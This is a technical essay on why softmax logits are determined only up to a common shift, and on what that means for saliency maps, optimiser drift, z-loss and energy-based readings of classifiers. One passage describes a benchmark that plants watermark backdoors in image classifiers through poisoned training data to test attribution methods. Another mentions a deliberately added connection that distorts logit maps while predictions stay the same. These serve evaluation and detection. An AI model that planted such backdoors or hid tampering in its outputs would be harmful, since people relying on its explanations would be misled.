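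The mean contrast gave almost the same maps as the logit. Wang and Wang attribute this to the division by 199, the number of other species, but the sum also contains 199 maps, so dividing by 199 does not by itself make the average small. If all the logits shared a strong pattern, the average would keep it, and subtracting the average would visibly change the map. The average map must therefore have been faint or had much the same pattern as the logit map.

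### What did not reproduce

The 2025 reproduction matched Wang and Wang's numerical results well, but not their maps. Its logit maps had much larger negative areas than positive ones in every image shown, whereas Wang and Wang had reported the opposite for maps that do not contrast classes. Wang and Wang do not describe how they drew their maps, and Eriksson and colleagues presume that a difference in drawing explains the mismatch.

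The equation for the pixel changes was also wrong. It should keep each pixel between $\max(x - \epsilon, 0)$ and $\min(x + \epsilon, 1)$, where $x$ is the original value and $\epsilon$ the largest permitted change. The printed version swaps max and min, and the resulting limits are too wide to ever apply, because the steps add up to at most $\epsilon$. The mistake would therefore affect only pixels that are already almost black or white. The printed value of $\epsilon$, 0.001, was a more serious error. Eriksson and colleagues had to write to the original authors to learn that the experiments had used 0.003.

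They also tried the weighted contrast on other methods and architectures. Results were similar with XGrad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, where the second choice's share rose to 0.504 with the logit map and 0.785 with the weighted map. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, most Grad-CAM maps of either kind made no sense. A method that traces attention back through the layers worked better, and contrasting the classes made its maps more detailed when two dishes in a photograph had similar probabilities.

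### Adding the logit to the log-probability

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* compares explanations of the logit, the probability and ReST (the sum of the logit and the log-probability) on the full ImageNet validation set. It applies Grad-CAM to ResNet-18 and explains the class the network predicts.

Each map is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying the image by its map keeps the highlighted pixels and darkens the rest, and multiplying by one minus the map does the reverse. Most of the scores depend on how the probability of the predicted class responds:

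| Score | Better if | Logit | Probability | ReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability when only highlighted pixels remain (%) | lower | 30.20 | 32.55 | 18.71 |
| Images whose probability rises when only highlighted pixels remain (%) | higher | 23.72 | 21.41 | 33.92 |
| Average drop in probability after removing highlighted pixels (%) | higher | 42.20 | 38.89 | 51.90 |
| Similarity to the map recomputed from the masked image | higher | 95.93 | 96.23 | 97.65 |
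| Size of the map | lower | 27.58 | 28.87 | 38.68 |
| Combined score | higher | 77.80 | 76.38 | 77.22 |

ReST does best on the first four scores, but its maps are about 40% larger than the logit maps. Larger maps have an advantage in the first three tests because they keep more of the image in the first two and remove more of it in the third. The paper warns about "Fake-CAM", a map that highlights every pixel but one and scores nearly perfectly on the first, second and fourth scores without explaining anything. The logit does slightly better than ReST on the combined score, which averages the drop, the similarity and the size.

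The size of ReST's lead is also hard to explain. When the network is nearly certain of its prediction, the ReST and logit maps are almost identical, so the whole gap would have to come from less certain images. Some of it may come from a difference between the runs. The ReST figures are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for ShapleyCAM, its own modification of Grad-CAM. However, the paper's figures for ordinary Grad-CAM with ReST differ from these by less than 0.2 on every score, so this mix-up alone explains almost none of the gap.

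Logit explanations also beat probability explanations on all three tests that measure probabilities. The calculus argument guarantees a win for the probability gradient only for small steps, and darkening most of an image is a large change. The comparison also depends on the logits that training happened to produce, because a common shift would change the logit and ReST columns.

### Scoring by logit or by probability

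Pixel perturbation is a widely used test of saliency maps. It ranks the pixels by a map, replaces the lowest-ranked ones with an uninformative value such as a constant, and measures the change in the model's output. A good map should rank pixels low only if replacing them changes the output little. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that some studies measure the change in the logit, $f_i(x + v) - f_i(x)$, where $v$ is the change to the image. Adding the same function $g$ to every logit changes this score by $g(x + v) - g(x)$, which can be any number.

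The three-class model shows the effect. Starting from $(1, 1)$, set one input at a time to zero:

| Input set to zero | Change in logit 1, original model | Change in logit 1, shifted model | Change in probability of class 1, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | −2 | 0 | −0.453 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | −5 | +0.122 |

If the test scores maps using the logit, the map $(2, 0)$ gets a perfect score for the original model and $(0, 5)$ gets one for the shifted model, although the two models make the same predictions. A logit map can therefore score perfectly on this test and still give no information about the predictions. If the test uses the probability instead, $x_1$ matters more than $x_2$ in both models.

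Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend always reporting the change in probability or accuracy with this test, rather than the change in the logit. They used accuracy to compare several networks, but a network that copes well with damaged images loses little accuracy whichever pixels are removed, so its maps look good. To address this, they added a second comparison, in which they used each network's maps to choose which pixels to remove from images shown to one fixed network.

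Eriksson and colleagues raise the opposite concern about the experiments on contrasts. They find it unsurprising that maps derived from the probability do better than maps derived from the logit, because all of those results use the class probability to measure relevance.

These two objections are not equally strong. Two models with identical predictions can get different logit scores for the same map, so a logit score does not measure how well a map explains the predictions. A probability score does, but using it to judge maps assumes that the predictions are what needs explaining. Someone who regards the logit as the network's real output would reject that assumption, and no result on a probability-scored test could change their mind. If we accept the assumption, the tests can compare maps that a common shift leaves unchanged, such as the mean and weighted contrasts.

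### Planting the cause of a prediction

Another approach is to build a network in which the cause of a prediction is known beforehand. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, retrained classifiers on data in which some images had a watermark and a false label. The networks learned to give that label to any image with the watermark. A good explanation of the label should highlight the watermark, so one can measure how much of the watermark a map highlights without choosing an output to score. Yang and colleagues also replaced the highlighted pixels with those of the clean image and checked whether the false label disappeared.

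They tested nine attribution methods on three image datasets. Grad-CAM and a related method generally did better with probabilities, and methods that integrate gradients along a path did better with logits. Results for methods that use gradients at the input varied by dataset. These findings are the reverse of what Lerma and Lucas advised. Their advice rested mostly on the argument about saturation, so the measurements are better evidence for networks of this kind.

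Yang and colleagues also found that the choice between explaining logits and explaining probabilities mattered less on datasets with more classes, and attributed this to softmax. But the datasets also differ in image size, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

They then tried Wang and Wang's contrastive output, which roughly matched the better of the two targets for path methods, but not for Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM result is odd, because without ReLU the weighted contrast ranks the pixels in the same order as the probability. Rounding may have distorted one of the maps, since the planted watermark makes the networks extremely confident, or the two versions may have differed in some other way.

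Yang and colleagues scored the maps by the change in the logit and by the change in the probability, and the methods performed consistently under both. A shift common to all the logits could have altered the logit scores but not the probability scores, so the agreement suggests that the shift did not vary much between images with and without the watermark.

That finding applies to the networks they trained, but an extra connection like the one in the altered VGG19 could make those networks' logit maps point to a corner of the image instead of the watermark. The advice to use logits with path methods therefore holds only if training leaves the common shift small.

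## What training does to the common shift

A common shift leaves every prediction unchanged, so predictions cannot show whether an ordinary trained network contains a large one. The network's weights can. For a network with a linear output head, the mean of the logits is

$$\bar f(x) = \bar w \cdot h(x) + \bar b,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the output head's rows and $\bar b$ the average bias. Each logit gradient is the gradient of the centred logit plus $\nabla \bar f(x)$, and a common shift changes only $\nabla \bar f(x)$. If training keeps $\bar w$ short, a logit saliency map will usually look much like a map of the centred logit. Whether it does depends mainly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

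### Gradient descent preserves the average row

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i - t_i$. The probabilities and the targets both sum to 1, so these derivatives sum to zero. By the chain rule, the gradient for row $w_i$ is $(p_i - t_i)\,h$, and the row gradients also sum to zero:

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \Big(\sum_i p_i - \sum_i t_i\Big) h = 0.$$

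Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates each weight by subtracting its gradient times a learning rate $\eta$. The row gradients sum to zero, so the changes to the rows cancel and their mean $\bar w$ never changes. For example, in the three-class model at $(1, 1)$, with class 1 as the label, the row gradients are $-0.335$, $0.245$ and $0.090$ times the vector $(1, 1)$.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2020) derives several conservation laws of training, including that the sum of each column of the output head stays constant. Noether's theorem in physics pairs each continuous symmetry with a conserved quantity. Here, adding one number to a whole column leaves the loss unchanged, and the conserved quantity is the column's sum. The paper's general theorem assumes infinitely small steps, and steps of realistic size break some of the other laws. The column sum still stays constant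 because the gradient's entries in that column add up to exactly zero at every step. This is true for each example separately, so random batches don't change the sum. Momentum doesn't either, because it only combines past gradients.

Weight decay, a common form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, does change the sum. With decay constant $\lambda$, each step multiplies $\bar w$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so after $n$ steps

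$$\bar w_n \approx e^{-\lambda \eta n}\, \bar w_0.$$

Kunin and colleagues tested the formula on a VGG-16 network trained for 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 object classes. The column sums of the last layer followed the predicted curves almost perfectly. Training for 100 epochs on 100,000 images in batches of 256 takes about 39,000 steps. Over that many steps with a learning rate of 0.1, $\bar w$ decays slowly if the decay constant is 0.0001, keeping 68% of its initial length, but keeps only 2% if the constant is 0.001.

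The length of the mean row $\bar w$ therefore depends on initialisation. Averaging $K$ independent random rows gives a vector about $1/\sqrt{K}$ times as long as a typical row, or about 3% of its length for 1,000 classes and 32% for ten. Training then usually lengthens the individual rows while $\bar w$ stays the same or shrinks. A classifier with many classes that starts from small random weights and trains with SGD should thus have a mean logit that is small compared with the differences between its logits. This would explain why the logit and mean-contrast maps nearly coincided for Wang and Wang's image classifiers, though this explanation is inferred from the maps, without measuring the shift.

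The law keeps the average row $\bar w$ at its initial value, whether large or small, but $\bar f(x)$ can still vary with the input through the hidden features.

### Adam moves the average row

Most language models train with Adam, which rescales the update of every weight separately. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and changes the weight by

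$$-\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The averages $m$ still sum to zero over the rows. After division by a different $\sqrt{v}$ for each row, they generally do not.

On the first step, after Adam's correction for starting its averages at zero, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is just the sign of the gradient. For the three-class model with a learning rate of 0.1, the changes to either coordinate of each row are:

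| Row | Gradient | SGD step | Adam step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true class) | −0.335 | +0.0335 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.245 | −0.0245 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.090 | −0.0090 | −0.1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

Tanaka and Kunin (2021) give a more general reason in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*. Plain gradient descent measures the length of a step by Euclidean distance, which does not change when the same vector is added to every row. Learning rules that measure distance differently need not respect the symmetries of the loss.

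Researchers observed the drift in language models before they knew its cause. One explanation, the "common enemy effect", was that each training example pulls the true token's row towards the hidden vector and pushes all the others away. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that this is incomplete, because the one pull exactly balances the many small pushes. They find that Adam's division by $\sqrt{v}$ upsets the balance. In their measurements, $v$ was roughly proportional to how often a token occurs in the training text (a linear fit had an average $R^2$ of 0.85). A token 10,000 times rarer than another therefore takes steps about 100 times larger for the same average gradient.

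Their remedy, Coupled Adam, replaces the separate values of $v$ for the different tokens with their average, which restores the zero sum. The table gives the length of the average row at the end of training and, in brackets, its size relative to the average length of a row:

| Model size | Training tokens | Adam | Coupled Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 5 billion | 1.10 (67%) | 0.02 (1%) | 0.00 (1%) |
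| 125 million | 10 billion | 1.58 (75%) | 0.05 (2%) | 0.01 (1%) |
| 125 million | 20 billion | 2.14 (82%) | 0.11 (3%) | 0.01 (2%) |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.87 (43%) | 0.23 (9%) | not tested |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.96 (41%) | 0.49 (14%) | not tested |

At 82%, the part that all the rows share is longer than the part that distinguishes a typical row from the others. The drift also grows with training. Coupled Adam did not remove it entirely in the larger models. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect, but did not test, that the cause is weight tying, which uses one matrix for both the input embeddings and the output head. The gradient that reaches this matrix from the input side need not sum to zero.

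Coupled Adam also lowered the test loss of the 125-million-parameter model from 3.03 to 2.97 on the largest dataset, though two of the larger models did slightly worse with it on smaller datasets. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) directly removes the shared direction from each update to the output head, which suppressed the drift and slightly improved validation performance. Rounding can cause drift too, because low-precision arithmetic can break the zero sum in the gradients before any optimiser uses them, as *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) notes.

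### When the logits diverge

A large common shift can destabilize a training run, because 16-bit arithmetic rounds away small differences between large logits. Google's developers encountered this instability while training the language model PaLM, according to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced it in small models with high learning rates. One model with 2.4 million parameters, trained at a learning rate of 0.1, developed very negative logits towards the end of training.

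Stollenwerk and colleagues used the same approach in January 2026 to compare remedies. They trained models of five sizes, from 16 million to 221 million parameters, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, each on 13.1 billion tokens. Without a remedy, the mean logit diverged at the higher learning rates. The norm of the average row $\bar w$ grew, and in the runs prone to failure $\bar w$ also aligned with the hidden vectors $h$, which makes $\bar w \cdot h$ larger.

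They scored each remedy by its learning-rate sensitivity. For each learning rate, one takes the final test loss, capped at the loss of an untrained model, and subtracts the best loss at any rate. The score is the average over the seven rates, so a method that trains equally well at all of them scores zero. The table gives the scores for models without weight tying:

| Model size | No remedy | Weight decay | Z-loss | Soft-capping | Penalty on average row | Centring after each step |
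|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.306 | 0.211 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| 29 million | 0.391 | 0.381 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| 57 million | 0.508 | 0.102 | 0.235 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 109 million | 0.344 | 0.231 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.051 |
| 221 million | 0.412 | 0.253 | 0.109 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.061 |

Whether a run diverges depends partly on chance, so the small gaps between the last three columns mean little. Those three remedies clearly beat z-loss in the larger models, and z-loss beats weight decay at all but one model size. The ranking was the same with weight tying.

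Weight decay shrinks every row, so it acts no more strongly on the average row than on the useful differences between rows. The decay that Stollenwerk and colleagues used was too weak to stop the mean logit from diverging.

**Z-loss** adds the penalty $\lambda (\log Z)^2$ to the loss, where $Z = \sum_j e^{f_j}$ is the softmax denominator. Adding $a$ to every logit adds $a$ to $\log Z$, so this penalty depends on the common shift even though cross-entropy does not. The usual value of $\lambda$ is 0.0001. With this value, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give $\log Z = 2.408$ and a penalty of 0.0006, while the shifted logits 5, 4 and 3 give $\log Z = 5.408$ and a penalty of 0.0029.

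Since $f_i = \log p_i + \log Z$, the z-loss penalty is zero exactly when every logit equals its log-probability. In the three-class model, the log-probabilities are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. Their mean is negative, as were the mean logits of the models trained with z-loss. If z-loss kept $\log Z$ at zero throughout a region, logit gradients there would equal log-probability gradients, which saturate. The argument that logits avoid saturation is therefore weaker for a model trained with a strong z-loss.

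*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of language models, describes training with z-loss at a coefficient of 0.0001. Two implementations of z-loss gave the same penalty but different gradients. The team found no effect on the training loss or on later tests, but retrained from the point where the implementations diverged as a precaution.

*Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (September 2026) examines those gradients. The gradient that z-loss passes back into the hidden layers is proportional to $\log Z \sum_i p_i w_i$. A large common shift enlarges $\log Z$, and a long average row can enlarge the sum. In further training of GPT-2 with a coefficient of 0.001, ten times the usual value, z-loss raised the 99th percentile of the gradient's length from 5.6 to 47.8. Subtracting the average row before applying z-loss kept that percentile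 at 5.7, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was slightly better than without any penalty (21.84 against 21.90). So lowering $\log Z$ with a penalty is not equivalent to removing the shift.

Soft-capping, the tanh bound in Gemma 2, is meant to keep logits within a range where rounding is harmless. It makes predictions depend on a shift added before the cap, so cross-entropy penalises a shift large enough to squeeze the gaps between logits. In the experiments, soft-capping held the mean logit at a moderate negative value but did not stop the average row from drifting.

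**Output embedding centering** either subtracts the average row $\bar w$ of the output embedding matrix from every row after each training step, or adds a penalty on the squared length of $\bar w$. Subtracting $\bar w$ leaves the loss and the gradients unchanged in exact arithmetic, and it has no setting to tune. If the head has no biases, it also keeps the mean logit at zero, so each logit equals its centred logit and a logit saliency map shows a quantity that the predictions determine.

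### The shift in finished language models

Published models that nobody has tampered with can have very large common shifts. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry* measured the mean logit on the validation text of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in seven public models. The table shows the value that the size of the mean logit exceeds for only 1% of tokens:

| Model | 99th percentile of the mean logit's size |
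|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 | 263.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 273.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 8.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 756.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.7 |

Subtracting the average row reduced all of these values to less than 0.005. Architecture alone does not explain the shift, because GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large belong to the same family and their values differ by a factor of more than 30.

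A large shift affects gradients only if it varies with the input, which the same measurements can roughly check. With the paper's diagnostic coefficient of 0.0001, the average z-loss penalty for Pythia-160M implies that $\log Z$ typically lies about 770 from its target, while its 99.9th percentile is 786. Because these values are so close, the shift must be nearly the same for most tokens. For GPT-2 the corresponding values are about 110 and 263, so its shift varies much more. Logit gradients are therefore probably more affected in GPT-2, although its shift is smaller. However, these values come from separate tokens and do not determine the shift's slopes between them.

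Kadav and colleagues found another sign that real output heads contain a sizeable shared part. Shifting the rows before 4-bit compression helped three other models as well as Phi-4-mini. The table gives the KL divergence from the original predictions with simple rounding, where $t$ is the multiple of the average row subtracted, chosen from 14 values between −2 and 8:

| Model | Original head | Average row removed ($t = 1$) | Best version |
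|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 1.23 | 0.811 | 0.351 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 1.12 | 0.978 | 0.531 |
| BLOOMZ-1.7B | 1.12 | 0.859 | 0.483 |
| XGLM-1.7B | 2.13 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

The heads of Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 already rounded well, and shifting them changed little. Phi-4-mini's perplexity was 11.65 at 16-bit precision, 40.57 after rounding the original head and 16.28 after rounding the shifted one.

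The best version of Phi-4-mini's head uses $t = 4$, which subtracts the average row four times. This increases the total error in the logits but moves it onto improbable tokens, where it does little harm. It also multiplies the mean logit, apart from any bias, by −3. Compressing the model this way would therefore reverse and triple the gradient of the mean logit, which could change every logit explanation for a reason unrelated to the model's predictions.

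### Brightness and contrast in image classifiers

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues found that the common shift in an image classifier can carry information about the image. They trained a generator to reconstruct 64-by-64-pixel images from the logits of ImageNet classifiers. Two of these were ResNet-152 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training, which makes a network robust to small malicious changes in its input.

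They then added the same constant to every logit and reconstructed the image again. For the robust network, constants between −0.3 and 0.3 changed the picture's contrast and sharpness, and sometimes the shapes in it. In a hockey scene, three players merged into one at larger shifts. The effect was much weaker for the standard network, which was tested with constants between −0.1 and 0.1. Its reconstructions lost meaningful content at the larger shifts in that range.

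The generator was trained only on ordinary logits, so its response to shifted ones might have been an artefact. A second experiment avoids this problem by not using the generator. Teterwak and colleagues made images brighter or darker and found the constant that, when added to the new logits, best recovered the old ones. With a least-squares fit, that constant is the old mean logit minus the new one. For the robust network it rose steadily with brightness, so brighter images had lower mean logits. For the standard network the relationship was weak and changed direction.

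Teterwak and colleagues note that a softmax classifier's loss gives no incentive to encode brightness in the common shift. They attribute the pattern to an inductive bias, a tendency of the training procedure that the data do not require. The conservation law allows this because, even if the average row never changes, the hidden features can change with brightness, and the product $\bar w \cdot h(x)$ changes with them. Logit vectors of the same class differed from their class mean by about 1.4 per logit, so the shifts were small, but the gradient of a small shift can still affect a saliency map.

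### Measuring the shift in a saliency map

The proof that a common shift can give a logit any gradient establishes a possibility. How much of a given network's logit gradient comes from the mean logit is an empirical matter, and the studies above mostly report the value of the mean logit, not its gradient. Anyone with the weights can measure the gradient directly. One backward pass from logit $i$ gives $\nabla f_i$, a second from the mean logit gives $\nabla \bar f$, and subtracting them gives the centred-logit gradient. A simple measure is the ratio

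$$r_i(x) = \frac{\lVert \nabla \bar f(x) \rVert}{\lVert \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla \bar f(x) \rVert}.$$

The cosine of the angle between the logit gradient and the centred-logit gradient shows how much the two maps disagree in direction. For class 1 of the three-class model:

| Model | Logit gradient | Centred-logit gradient | Ratio $r_1$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (4/3, −1/3) | 0.54 | 0.97 |
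| Shifted by $-2x_1 + 5x_2$ | (0, 5) | (4/3, −1/3) | 4.0 | −0.24 |

When the ratio is close to zero, the logit map is nearly a map of the centred logit, and the arbitrariness makes little difference for that image. When the ratio is large, much of the map depends on a part of the logits that the predictions do not determine. The ratio can vary between images and between networks of one family, so a low ratio for one model does not imply a low ratio for another.

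Comparing logit maps with centred-logit maps could also reveal deliberate tampering that leaves the predictions unchanged. Lerma and Lucas added a connection to a VGG19 network that dominated the logit maps but cancels out of the centred logits, so the two kinds of map would disagree sharply.

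## Reading logits as the energies of a density model

The part of a logit gradient that cannot be determined from the predictions may still carry information. One influential proposal treats a classifier as a model of the inputs as well as the labels, so that raising all of an input's logits by the same amount makes that input more probable. A logit gradient then carries information about both how the model classifies an input and how typical the input is.

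### Energy-based models

A density model assigns a number $p(x)$ to every possible input, with higher numbers for more probable inputs. The numbers must be positive and must integrate to 1, which is an awkward requirement for a neural network. An energy-based model avoids it by letting the network compute any real number $E(x)$, the energy, and defining

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-E(x)}\, dx.$$

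Low energy means high density. The normalising constant $Z$ is an integral over every possible input, which nobody can compute for images with 150,528 values. But $Z$ is the same for all inputs, so it cancels when one compares the densities of two images. It also disappears from the score, which in statistics means the gradient of a log-density with respect to the input:

$$\nabla \log p(x) = -\nabla E(x).$$

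### Logits as a joint density

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, take the energy of an input $x$ paired with class $i$ to be $-f_i(x)$. This gives a joint density of inputs and classes:

$$p(x, i) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j \int e^{f_j(x)}\, dx.$$

(This is not the $Z$ of z-loss, which varies with the input.) Summing over the classes gives the density of the input alone,

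$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}{Z},$$

and Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $i$ given $x$:

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{p(x, i)}{p(x)} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

This is softmax. The joint model therefore makes exactly the classifier's predictions, and it uses the same weights.

The density of inputs within one class follows in the same way. Let $Z_i = \int e^{f_i(x)}\, dx$. The model gives class $i$ an overall probability of $Z_i / Z$, and dividing the joint density by it leaves

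$$p(x \mid i) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z_i}, \qquad \nabla \log p(x \mid i) = \nabla f_i(x).$$

The logit gradient is thus the score of the class-conditional density. Srinivas and Fleuret derive this by assuming that all classes are equally probable, which makes every $Z_i$ equal to $Z/K$. The assumption is unnecessary because $Z_i$ does not depend on $x$. For example, if the inputs of the three-class model lie between 0 and 1, $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ are 3.195, 1.718 and 1. The classes then have unequal overall probabilities of 0.540, 0.291 and 0.169, but the score for class 1 is still $(2, 0)$.

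Under this reading, some familiar uses of logits become operations on a density. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that searching for the image with the largest logit, as Simonyan and colleagues did to visualise a class, amounts to searching for a peak of $p(x \mid i)$. Deleting pixels changes the logit by the logarithm of the ratio of the damaged image's density to the original's. Simonyan's penalty on extreme pixels, which subtracts $\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$ from the logit, multiplies the density by a Gaussian centred on the blank image.

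### The predictive part and the density part

Write $A(x) = \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$ for the log-sum-exp of the logits. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives an exact split:

$$f_i(x) = \log p_i(x) + A(x).$$

Because $A(x) = \log p(x) + \log Z$, a logit is the log-probability of its class plus the log-density of the input, up to a constant. The gradient splits the same way:

$$\nabla f_i = \nabla \log p_i + \nabla A, \qquad \nabla A = \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j.$$

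For class 1 of the three-class model at $(1, 1)$, before and after adding $-2x_1 + 5x_2$ to every logit:

| Model | Logit gradient | Predictive part | Density part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (0.670, −0.245) | (1.330, 0.245) |
| Shifted | (0, 5) | (0.670, −0.245) | (−0.670, 5.245) |

The original saliency map is zero for $x_2$ because raising $x_2$ lowers the log-probability of class 1 given the input and raises the log-density of the input at the same rate, so the two effects cancel.

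### What a common shift does to the density

Adding $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies every $e^{f_j(x)}$ by $e^{g(x)}$. The class probabilities stay the same, while the density becomes

$$\tilde p(x) = \frac{Z}{\tilde Z}\, e^{g(x)}\, p(x),$$

where $\tilde Z$ is the new normalising constant. Any positive density $q$ can be reached this way. Setting $g = \log q - A$ turns the logits into $\log p_i + \log q$, whose exponentials sum to $q$. The chosen $q$ could be the true density of the training photographs or a density concentrated on television static, and the classifier would label every image as before.

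Setting $g = -A$ makes each logit equal to its class's log-probability. The exponentiated logits then sum to 1 at every input, so the density is flat. Z-loss is zero in exactly this case, so a strong z-loss flattens the density.

The table gives the density at the corners of the unit square for three versions of the three-class model, all with identical predictions:

| Input | Original logits | Shifted by $-2x_1 + 5x_2$ | Shifted by $-A$ |
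|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.51 | 0.04 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1.59 | 0.02 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.80 | 9.83 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1.88 | 3.13 | 1 |

In the original model $(1, 0)$ is twice as probable as $(0, 1)$. In the shifted model it is about 550 times less probable.

### Does every classifier contain a generative model?

Grathwohl and colleagues write that a generative model is "hidden within every standard discriminative model". They acknowledge the shift, saying that their density uses an extra degree of freedom in the logits. But adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change cross-entropy, so training with cross-entropy alone doesn't push the density to match the data. The resulting density is a by-product of training, like the mean logit.

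The logits may not define a density. If the inputs of the three-class model can be any real numbers, $e^{2x_1} + e^{x_2} + 1$ exceeds 1 everywhere, so its integral is infinite and no choice of $Z$ makes it a density. On an unbounded input space, a density exists only if the log-sum-exp falls steeply enough far from the data, and cross-entropy does nothing to make it fall this way. Pixel values have a fixed range, so $Z$ is finite for image classifiers with continuous logits, but the resulting density can give most of its probability to images unlike any photograph.

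One can define a density algebraically from the logits of any classifier with bounded inputs, but that density does not describe what the classifier has learned.

### Training the density as well

Grathwohl and colleagues' remedy is to train the density too. Their joint energy-based model, or JEM, maximises

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x).$$

The $\log p(y \mid x)$ term is ordinary cross-entropy training. The $\log p(x)$ term equals $A(x) - \log Z$, and its derivative with respect to the weights $\theta$ is

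$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial A(x)}{\partial \theta} - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\left[\frac{\partial A(x')}{\partial \theta}\right],$$

where the average runs over inputs $x'$ drawn from the model's own density. An update raises the log-sum-exp on real images and lowers it on images that the model generates. When the two kinds of image match, the terms cancel on average and the density stops changing. A common shift now affects the loss, because raising all the logits on static would make static more probable and photographs less so.

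Generating the images is the expensive part. JEM uses Langevin dynamics, which starts from an image $x_0$ and repeatedly takes a step uphill in log-density with some noise added:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{s}{2} \nabla A(x_t) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $s$ is the step size and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with variance $s$. The gradient in this formula is the density part of the logit gradient, which the predictions leave free.

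Each sampling step takes about as much computation as one ordinary training update. Grathwohl and colleagues needed at least 80 steps per update for stable training when they started each sample from fresh noise. They cut this to 20 by storing 10,000 earlier samples and continuing from those, restarting from noise 5% of the time. Even then, training often diverged, and they had to restart from a saved copy or use a lower learning rate. The noise they added at each step had a standard deviation of 0.01, while the theory requires 1.41 for their step size. Their sampler therefore mostly climbs towards peaks of the density, and the trained density fits the data only roughly.

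On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9% of test images correctly, against 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Most of the gap came from leaving out batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features during training. That omission alone raised the error from 4.2% to 6.4%. Training on the same joint likelihood split as $\log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y)$ reduced accuracy to 30.1%. The two objectives are mathematically equal, but JEM's split computes the classification term exactly, so sampling error affects only the density term.

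The 100 generated images with the highest fitted density were all cars. Samples nearly always looked like frogs after a few Langevin steps and like cars after many. Grathwohl and colleagues attributed this to a flaw in reusing samples.

In *JEM++*, Yang and Ji (2021) found that when training diverged, the sampler had produced pixels with extreme values. They limited the size of each sampling step and started the sampler from a distribution estimated from the training images, which also made batch normalisation usable.

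Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, used JEMs to study human vision. They weighted the two terms by a coefficient $\alpha$, from 0 for pure classification to 1 for pure density modelling, and trained eleven models with the same architecture on each dataset. They compared the models with people on six benchmarks, including judgements of gloss, uncertainty about ambiguous images, and the choice between conflicting shape and texture cues.

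The most human-like model always had an intermediate $\alpha$. The best $\alpha$ was about 0.3 for agreement between attribution maps and the regions that people marked as useful for recognition, and about 0.8 for matching human uncertainty. On tasks that require classification, the failure of $\alpha = 1$ is weak evidence because that model never learned to classify. The failure of $\alpha = 0$ is more informative because that model is an ordinary classifier.

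In another experiment, they ran Langevin steps on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, then classified the results. For models with $\alpha$ of 0.3 or more, the steps shifted the classifications towards shape. For the plain classifier ($\alpha = 0$), the steps had almost no effect, so its hidden density did not favour images with coherent shapes.

The computation required remains an obstacle. For ImageNet, Chang Ortega and colleagues trained on compressed representations from a separate image encoder instead of on pixels, and still allowed four to five days on one GPU for each model.

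### Energy scores for unfamiliar inputs

The best-known use of the implicit density is out-of-distribution detection, and it needs no extra training. The goal is to spot inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. The simplest detector flags inputs whose largest softmax probability is low. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed instead flagging inputs whose energy $-A(x)$ is high, or equivalently whose log-sum-exp $A(x)$ is low.

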